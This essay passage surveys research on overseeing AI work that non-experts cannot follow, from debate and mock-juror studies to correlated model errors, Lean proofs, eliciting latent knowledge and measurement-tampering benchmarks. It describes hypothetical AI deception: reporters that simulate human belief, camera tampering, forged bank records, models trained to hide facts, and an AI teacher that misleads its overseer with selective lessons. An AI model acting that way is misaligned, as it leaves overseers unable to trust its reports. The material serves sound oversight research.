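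Style alone can't account for the whole effect, because the longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason and the anchoring versions changed where earlier information came up. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so the 8.6 points reflect techniques already selected for working on AI judges. The figure is a poor estimate of the usual effect of jargon or long-windedness, but it is relevant to debate training, which also selects for whatever wins.

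Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The apparent effect of speaking order is much larger than that of the rewriting, but there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The difference could also be explained by the two stories in which the correct side spoke second being harder.

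Among judges who explained their verdicts in writing, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Looking for such evidence may help, or some stories may have had clearer evidence to cite. Either way, these judges already understood what a clue is and why it matters. Someone who can't tell which evidence matters is less able to resist a fluent argument.

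### Opposing experts before mock jurors

Courts have long relied on a form of debate. Michael and colleagues compare their procedure to litigation, in which each side's lawyer tries to win by any strategy the rules allow. In its 1993 ruling on scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to help protect jurors from weak science. The jurors described earlier, who overlooked confounds and biased interviewers, had not heard an opposing expert explain those flaws.

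*The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested whether an opposing expert would help jurors recognise unreliable expert evidence. Mock jurors read about a trial in which a defence expert presented research. Levett and Kovera varied the quality of that research and whether a prosecution expert responded. In some versions, the prosecution expert addressed the methods of the defence expert's study.

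Jurors convicted more often when they read testimony from an opposing expert, whether or not that expert had discussed the methods. They became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at distinguishing good research from bad. An invented example shows why the distinction matters:

| | Sound work the judge accepts | Flawed work the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 80% |
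| Critic makes the judge more sceptical | 60% | 60% |
| Critic helps the judge tell the difference | 80% | 60% |

A critic that only makes a judge more sceptical and a critic that helps the judge tell flawed work from sound work both reduce the amount of flawed work that gets approved, so an experiment that used only flawed work couldn't distinguish between them. The mock jurors resembled a judge who had only become more sceptical. In the three successful pairings of AI models, the rate of wrongly approved solutions fell by seven to ten percentage points while the rate of wrongly rejected ones stayed about the same. This result is closer to that of a judge who can tell flawed work from sound work.

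The AI judges could run the critic's counterexample themselves. A juror who hears one expert criticise another's method cannot check the criticism in a similar way, unless the expert makes the fault obvious through an everyday comparison. Many jurors probably had to take the criticism on trust, and two experts contradicting each other gave them a reason to discount both.

Other explanations are possible. Jurors may expect experts hired by opposing sides to disagree regardless of the evidence, and these jurors read a transcript, so they couldn't question either expert. A verdict also depends on more than one study. Still, the experiment suggests that pointing out a fault, and even discussing the method behind it, may not be enough for a judge who doesn't already understand the idea.

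### Which experiments test a concept gap

To test a concept gap, an experiment needs judges who lack the relevant concept and a question that doesn't reveal it to them. In most experiments with non-expert judges, the question reveals the concept.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | What the question told them |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | The issue and both answers |
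| Code pilots | Knowledge of programming | The code and both possible outputs |
| Carro and colleagues | Familiarity with the subject | Both competing claims |
| Elasky and colleagues | The critic's ability, in the successful pairings | The problem and a proposed solution |
| Liu and colleagues | The story | The names of two suspects |
| Levett and Kovera | Probably an understanding of research design | Only that they had to reach a verdict |

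A judge choosing between two answers can see from them what is at issue, as people could from the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. The AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments instead had to decide whether a solution contained an unspecified fault, but they may have had all the concepts they needed.

Only the mock trial comes close to testing judges who lack the concepts to know where to look. Its jurors had to notice for themselves that the research might be flawed, and an opponent then helped some of them. But the evidence that they lacked the concepts is indirect, and comes mainly from other experiments in which similar people failed to rate flawed studies lower.

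The sandwiching experiment with the drug summary could test debate only if it included sound analyses as well as flawed ones, with a capable AI to defend each. Some critics would need to raise true objections and others false but plausible ones, because otherwise a judge who believed every critic would get a perfect score. The researchers would also need to find out which judges already knew about immortal time bias. Asking beforehand would give the idea away, so they could ask after the verdict, or first see which judges spotted the same fault unaided in a different analysis.

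## Checks that do not require understanding the domain

An overseer who can't follow an argument about a piece of work can sometimes test the work against something its author doesn't control, such as another party's records or a future event. For example, the SEC's examiners didn't need to understand Madoff's strategy to ask other institutions whether his trades had taken place.

### Four checks on the drug trial

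| Check | What goes in | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside confirmation | A record, and another party who holds a copy | Invented or altered records | The records are genuine, but the conclusion drawn from them is wrong |
| Advance prediction | A specific forecast, written down before anyone knows the result | Claims that turn out to be false | The test repeats the flaw, or the result comes too late |
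| Redoing the work | The same question and raw material, given to someone else | Slips, and choices on which competent people differ | Both make the same mistake |
| Rephrasing | Several questions whose answers have to fit together | Contradictions | The answers are wrong but consistent |

Confirming the records with outside sources would only make the accountant more confident in the faulty drug analysis. The hospital's date for every death and the pharmacy's date for every prescription would match the file, because the AI invented nothing. Even where records are false, the check fails if the party under review handles the confirmation.

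Testing an AI's forecast in a new trial can expose a mistake in its reasoning. Suppose the AI predicts that a drug will halve deaths, and researchers randomly assign 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a sugar pill. In the original trial, 40 of the 100 patients died. If the drug has no effect, about 40 should die in each new group, rather than the 20 predicted for the drug group. An accountant with no medical training could then see that the forecast was wrong without knowing why.

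The accountant also has to decide in advance how patients will be counted. About 20 patients in each group would die before their first dose. If the AI again moved the 20 in the drug group to the untreated column, it would report that 20 of 80 treated patients died (25%), compared with 60 of 120 untreated ones (50%). These are the same rates as in the first trial, so the false claim would seem to have passed a hard test. A rule that every patient is counted in the group they drew prevents this. The accountant can apply the rule without understanding it, but someone who understood the problem had to write it.

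Fresh trials take years, so an overseer who must decide this week might instead ask the AI to predict what another hospital's existing records will show. Those records would probably contain early deaths too, and the same method of counting would seem to confirm the benefit again.

A second analyst who is given the AI's table will reproduce its percentages. If the accountant gives her only the patients' files and the question of whether the drug works, she has to choose a starting date herself. If she starts from the day the drug became available, she finds that 25% of patients died in each group, and the accountant learns from the disagreement that one of the two analyses is wrong. But she may make the same mistake as the AI. Two of the studies that Suissa examined reported almost the same benefit, yet both teams had mishandled immortal time.

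Rewording the question does little by itself. Whether it is asked if taking the drug lowers the risk of death or if going without it raises the risk, the AI can answer yes from the same table. Asking for the result in smaller pieces works better. An accountant might ask for deaths by month, out of a habit of splitting annual sales that way. If the drug became available only after the first month, there might be 20 deaths among the untreated and none among the treated in that month, and ten in each group in the remaining months. The whole difference would then come from a month when nobody was taking the drug. This check helps only if the accountant happens to split the deaths by date rather than by age or hospital.

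### What a layperson can learn about rival experts

If a second analyst disagrees with the AI, the accountant has to decide which of them to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper, asked how a layperson could have good reasons for trusting one expert over another while remaining a layperson. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
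- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments give a layperson only limited help in judging who is right. Experts argue largely in statements that Goldman calls esoteric for laypeople, meaning that laypeople can't judge whether they are true. A layperson often can't tell how well these statements support the conclusion either. But a layperson can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, since coached witnesses and skilled debaters give those too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so speed and smoothness are even weaker evidence of knowledge in their case.

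An overseer who relies on credentials is relying on the judgment of whoever awarded them. Examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept, so a degree is little evidence that its holder avoids a mistake the whole field makes. An AI system's high score on a test written by specialists has the same limit.

A layperson can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than they can judge the expert's arguments. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder to spot, because the layperson has no unbiased expert to compare the others with. The same problem arises with AI models when their developers have all trained them to win human approval.

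Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can later check some claims that only experts can assess today. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, especially if the question has thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient. Laypeople can then place some trust in people this expert has trained or recommended.

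An AI system can build a long track record quickly, but the record covers only questions whose answers somebody eventually learned. If nobody discovers that a drug analysis was wrong, it will count as a success or not count at all.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts' reliability solves the problem either.

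### When agreement adds nothing

Counting the experts on each side is tempting, but Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if he is usually right. To see why, suppose that expert X supports a claim, and expert Y agrees. The strength of the evidence is the product of two ratios:

[P(X supports it | true) ÷ P(X supports it | false)] × [P(Y agrees | X supports it, true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X supports it, false)]

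If X would support the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, X's support multiplies the odds that it is true by four. Someone who began with even odds should become 80% confident. If an equally reliable Y reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again, and confidence rises to 94%. But if Y goes along with X 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement leaves confidence at 80%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

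Y's agreement with X adds evidence for a claim if Y would sometimes have rejected the claim when X wrongly accepted it. Y could run a separate experiment, or could listen to X's reasons and test them against objections X never considered before agreeing.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Two AI models can make the same mistakes even if neither has seen the other's answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

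On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so at least one disagreed with the majority in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. An overseer could therefore investigate whenever a model disagrees, instead of accepting the majority answer. This would also flag many correct answers, and the overseer would still have to work out whether the dissenting model was right.

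More capable models may not make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more. Models that shared a developer or a basic design also agreed more, so it may help to check one company's model with another's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much that helps. They gave true and false claims to 15 models with downloadable weights and measured false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

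P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, five times as many. If the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, 5% get past both, and the weaker model catches nothing that the better one missed.

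In the experiments, pairs of models answering in text agreed that 13% of false claims were true. Reading the answers from the models' internal activity instead reduced this to 9%, but only because the readings were more accurate. The errors were as closely correlated as before. With these readings, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would do better to pick a second model for its accuracy than merely because it comes from another family.

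These models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues think the overlap may be greater when models judge each other's work. The accountant's problem could be worse still, because models learn from published research, in which immortal time bias is common, and several of them could have learned the same error from the same papers.

Gorbett and colleagues also measured what rephrasing can catch by asking models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, which anyone can see without knowing arithmetic. If two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, an overseer can count six shared errors without an answer key. In the other four, at least one model has accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks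 the same as a correct answer to an overseer without the key. The check therefore catches few shared mistakes when models answer consistently, however many they make.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematics has the strongest check that needs no understanding of the argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software such as Lean checks the steps, so people can accept a proof that is far too long to read without following it or trusting its author. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, runs to about 13 million lines.

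People still have to read the statement, because the computer only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. A blog post for mathematicians, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a faulty version of Fermat's theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least three. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but should reject every attempt to prove it.

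A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version that replaced the equation with a subtraction that had to equal zero. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied this version for 20, because 6 − 20 came out as zero, and for every other even number from six upwards. All six automatic checks correctly accepted the proof, because it did establish the statement as written, but that statement wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

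Anyone reading the conjecture in Lean would need to know how Lean's subtraction works, so a concept gap can reappear even here. The gap covers far less material, though long definitions can still make the statement hard to check. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

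Some formal proofs don't address the main result of the paper they accompany. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### The Yang–Mills review

In the same month, OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with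 the informal one. They couldn't look up the central definition in Lean because, according to the lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Lean didn't yet have a definition of a quantum field theory.

The experts found a problem that the proof checker couldn't have found. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, and proof checkers don't examine attribution.

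A layperson could have run the software and confirmed that every step was valid, but wouldn't have known that the theorem was too weak. The computer had done almost all of the checking, so the experts could spend their time on the small part that needed their concepts.

Most of the work that overseers review can't be stated precisely enough for a program to prove it correct. A program could prove that 10 out of 40 is half the rate of 30 out of 60, but the accountant reviewing the drug analysis wants to know whether the drug saves lives. To state that formally, somebody would have to define a fair comparison between treated and untreated patients. The faulty analysis would fail a definition written by someone with the right concept, but the accountant might write one that it passes. The proof would then be valid without showing that the drug saves lives. For questions such as whether a policy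 is wise or an essay is good, even specialists may not agree on what a correct answer would be.

### Counting passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* asks how many small checks a person should make before accepting a claim they can't check as a whole. In its main example, an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", draws one at random, and compares the schedule with the original records. Two error rates matter in each round:

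- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so q is 99%.
- **c** is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

The paper assumes the worst about mistakes, namely that a badly executed check always passes a false claim. The chance that a false claim passes a round is then at most:

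1 − c(1 − q)

After each passed check, the person divides one by this figure and multiplies the result by those from earlier checks. They accept the claim if the product reaches 20, and reject it if any check fails or their time runs out. This rule keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most 5%, however the AI adapts its answers. For a 1% limit, the product must reach 100.

Human mistakes make the guarantee costly. They weaken the evidence from each pass, so the person needs more checks, and each check is another chance to reject a true claim by accident. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly executed check half the time, and the AI always supplies what the person needs:

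| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed for the 5% limit | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 8% |

The schedule is harder to check because the organiser learns so little from each random draw. With 100 requirements and 90% of checks carried out correctly, the organiser would need more than 300 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would be almost zero. The actual chance might be higher, since a botched check can still pass a true claim. The organiser can also follow up suspicious entries between random draws, as long as they decide beforehand how often to draw at random.

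Splitting up the work can still help if the smaller checks are much easier. The paper compares two ways of checking the result when two large tables of numbers are multiplied. Redoing the multiplication by hand leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result, because the person may make a mistake. Five quick random tests leave a 3.3% chance. These figures depend on human error rates that the researchers assumed rather than measured.

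The guarantee also requires a complete list. The organiser's list is complete because any conflict must break at least one of its requirements. For the drug analysis, the accountant might list correct totals, genuine records and no duplicated patients. A check drawn at random from that list can never expose a problem with the starting dates, so q is 100% and a pass is no evidence that the dates are right. The accountant, believing the list complete, would still count each pass as evidence and eventually accept the analysis, wrongly thinking that the limit on error was 5%.

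The researchers haven't tested the method on people. In simulations without the acceptance rule, a smaller AI model questioned a larger one and decided whether to accept its answer. On GPQA's Diamond questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong answers unchanged, compared with 101 of its 151 right ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The paper suggests Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims, and so challenged only the ones it partly understood.

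## Translating the AI's knowledge and teaching the overseer new concepts

External records, forecasts and random checks don't give the overseer any new concepts. Researchers have also tried to close the gap between what the AI knows and what the overseer can understand. The AI could report what it knows in terms the overseer already understands, or it could teach the overseer the concepts they lack.

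### A diamond that only looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a hypothetical vault full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so the owner trains an AI to predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out whichever sequence looks best. But nobody can follow the more complicated sequences, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video still looks perfect.

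More cameras would help until the system found a plan that fooled those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather use information the prediction model already has. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the model must account for the tampering, so its calculations contain information that would change the owner's mind. The researchers call this latent knowledge, and they want to train a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

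The idea is attractive when an overseer lacks a concept, because the owner can understand the answer without understanding the theft. The accountant has never thought about starting dates but understands the question "Would as many of these patients have died without the drug?" An honest "yes" would be enough to stop the accountant from approving the analysis. This works only if the AI knows its report is wrong, because an AI that had learned to count patients wrongly could honestly answer "no".

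### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter might learn to translate the model's knowledge into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. Or it might learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video, which they call a human simulator.

| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
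|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and alters the camera undetectably | It is there | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so researchers can train the reporter on them. But both reporters get all three right, so this training favours neither. The fourth case would separate them, but people don't know the right answer to it. If it ends up in the training data, they will label it "there", and training will favour the human simulator. An accountant labelling drug analyses as sound or unsound would likewise label every case of immortal time bias as sound.

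Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person plan the theft and label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera. The planner uses number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The planner's label is correct, so training penalises a reporter that imitates the observer. But it doesn't penalise a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough person who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack that people lack the concepts to think of, such as one based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

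An overseer could also compare the reporter's answers across cases. If two thefts are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the reporter is probably simulating a person. The overseer could notice this without knowing how the tampering worked. However, a bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues reject any method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that these methods could fail, not that they usually would.

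### Tests with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into thousands of short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list and then runs commands from a protector and a robber. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as one, and whether its description mentions one. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and other commands falsify the shine reading and the description.

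The researchers gave a language model 5,000 simple programs whose measurements they could trust and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three measurements were positive even though the diamond was gone. The researchers didn't tell the model which ones these were. The task was to use the model's internal activity to distinguish them from programs in which the diamond was really there.

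One method relied on failed tampering, which leaves measurements that contradict each other. If they show something in the vault as hard as a diamond but nothing as shiny, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the AI's internal activity that goes with such contradictions, then applied it to cases in which all the measurements agreed. On stories about an AI that might forge its company's bank records to meet a profit target, this method worked best of those they tried, but fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the baselines did better than the new methods at telling correct computer functions from faulty ones that passed their tests.

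Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering themselves rather than training an AI to do it, so a real system's tampering might leave different traces. The contradiction method would also be of little use to the accountant, because the drug trial's records contain no contradictions.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Work in 2025 and 2026 has made it easier to uncover things a language model knows but doesn't say. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but claimed not to know the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to discover the secret. The most effective techniques supplied the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which required no access to its internal activity. But the researchers had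 trained the secret into the model, and it was something people already have a word for.

Other methods read the AI's internal activity directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a study by Mallen and Belrose in which simple readings of this activity recovered right answers even when a model's written answers were wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English. The overseer still has to think of the question, which novices struggled to do.

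Natural language autoencoders remove the need for a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together:

1. One model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description.
2. The other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone.
3. Both receive a better score the closer the rebuilt activity is to the original.

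People don't label the descriptions as true or false, so this score doesn't directly reward telling them what they already believe. That avoids the main problem with the reporter's training. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions also become more informative during training.

A description only has to make sense to the second model to score well, and a person might read the same words differently. It is also hard to prove a description wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The mention of dogs is unlikely to reflect what the model was computing, but researchers can't rule it out.

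A model trained to read internal activity can develop blind spots too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on activity from models with a hidden concept could make it worse, rather than better, at reporting that concept. An overseer who lacked the concept wouldn't notice that it was missing from the oracle's answers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes training a model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, and telling it how good the oversight is. In use, the model is instructed to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The hope is that it has learned how answers change as oversight improves and can continue the pattern. But if every overseer in training lacked a concept, the model could fit all the examples without using that concept in an answer.

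### When no human term fits

Translation is easiest when the AI's concepts are more detailed than the overseer's. If the vault's model tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter can search those points to determine whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose concepts don't correspond to human ones at all. An AI might use principles about how ideas spread to predict how a society will change, without ever referring to what any individual wants. Its calculations might also be too messy to explain briefly.

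Chess programs provide some evidence that human and AI concepts overlap in places and differ in others. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers. Human concepts may therefore be least useful for understanding the parts of a model that contribute most to its performance.

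If no human term fits, an overseer can still ask about outcomes that people understand, such as whether the diamond is there or the patient is alive. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions like these, which have clear answers, and think answering them might be enough to use a powerful AI safely. The overseer couldn't expect a reliable answer to a vaguer question such as "Are these two groups comparable?", and would learn from the answers that something was wrong but not why. Learning why might also require an AI that is much more expensive to train. Christiano and colleagues suggest this could be true of an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does, compared with one that only predicts its shape.

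### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts that machines have and humans don't. They give the example of a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, a leading professional Go player. The program may have recognised a general pattern that people had no name for and still don't fully understand.

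One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could express any machine concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but ask how people would manage if they had to describe a house every time instead of using the word. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". Similarly, statisticians can say "immortal time bias" instead of writing a page about starting dates.

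A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded them that the machine's concept might differ from what people mean by sentiment. But naming a concept doesn't make people understand it, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say the concept must also be one the learner is able to grasp.

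They show how to add a word to a language model, which stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers create a list for the new word and leave everything else in the model unchanged. They then collect prompts that contain the word, each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and adjust the new list to minimise the average penalty:

average of L(x, y₁, y₀)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer with the concept, and y₀ is the answer without it. The penalty L is larger when the model favours y₀. The model handles prompts that don't use the word exactly as it did before.

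Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to a model. One new word made the model much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a secret number from one to nine, the original model kept choosing five or seven and had only about a 20% chance of success in 100 guesses. The second word raised that chance substantially.

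The third experiment went in the other direction. The researchers had the model score its own answers, and trained a word to stand for whatever the model scored highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of five on the model's own scale, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The researchers read the answers and saw that the model scored effusive language highly and refusals low. This taught them something about the model's preferences, but hardly a new concept.

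In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a model to explain its new words. They tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, the words produced an average of 92% of the intended change in the model's answers, and the longer explanations produced 83%. When the concept was overusing "like", the word produced the full change but the explanation produced only 32%.

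This test shows whether an explanation works on a machine, but a person might still misunderstand it. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant answering in a single sentence. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and a second model's replies also became much shorter. "Lack" passes the test, but no English speaker would guess what it means here. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders could contain words like this, since a machine judges them too. Neither paper on new words tested whether people could learn a machine's concept.

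### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters without using words.

They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training. For each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that scores the chosen line at least as highly at every step:

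v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

Here z is the network's internal activity for a position, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Of the lists that met this condition, they picked the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out anything irrelevant.

Most of the candidates weren't useful for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating a candidate concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining concept better than patterns from human games could, and removed another 27.1%. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both steps.

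The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
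| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

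Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes with that pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. The study also had no group that attempted both sets of puzzles without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from the grandmasters learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

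It is also an easy case. The learners were among the world's best chess players, and chess players routinely learn from puzzles. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so its moves could reliably be used as the correct answers. A player given a puzzle also knows there is something to find, whereas the accountant would have to recognise immortal time bias in an ordinary file. And the filter removed any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, though an overseer might need one of those.

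### A teacher who chooses the lesson

AlphaZero was trained only to win at chess, so it had no reason to mislead the grandmasters, but an AI system that teaches its own overseer may have one. It could teach the accountant about "as-treated analysis", a real term for counting patients by the treatment they received rather than the group they were assigned to. Everything in the lesson could be true, and the accountant would come away thinking that the drug summary followed an accepted method. The AI could also give an excellent course on sample sizes and leave out starting dates. The accountant would then know more about statistics and be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

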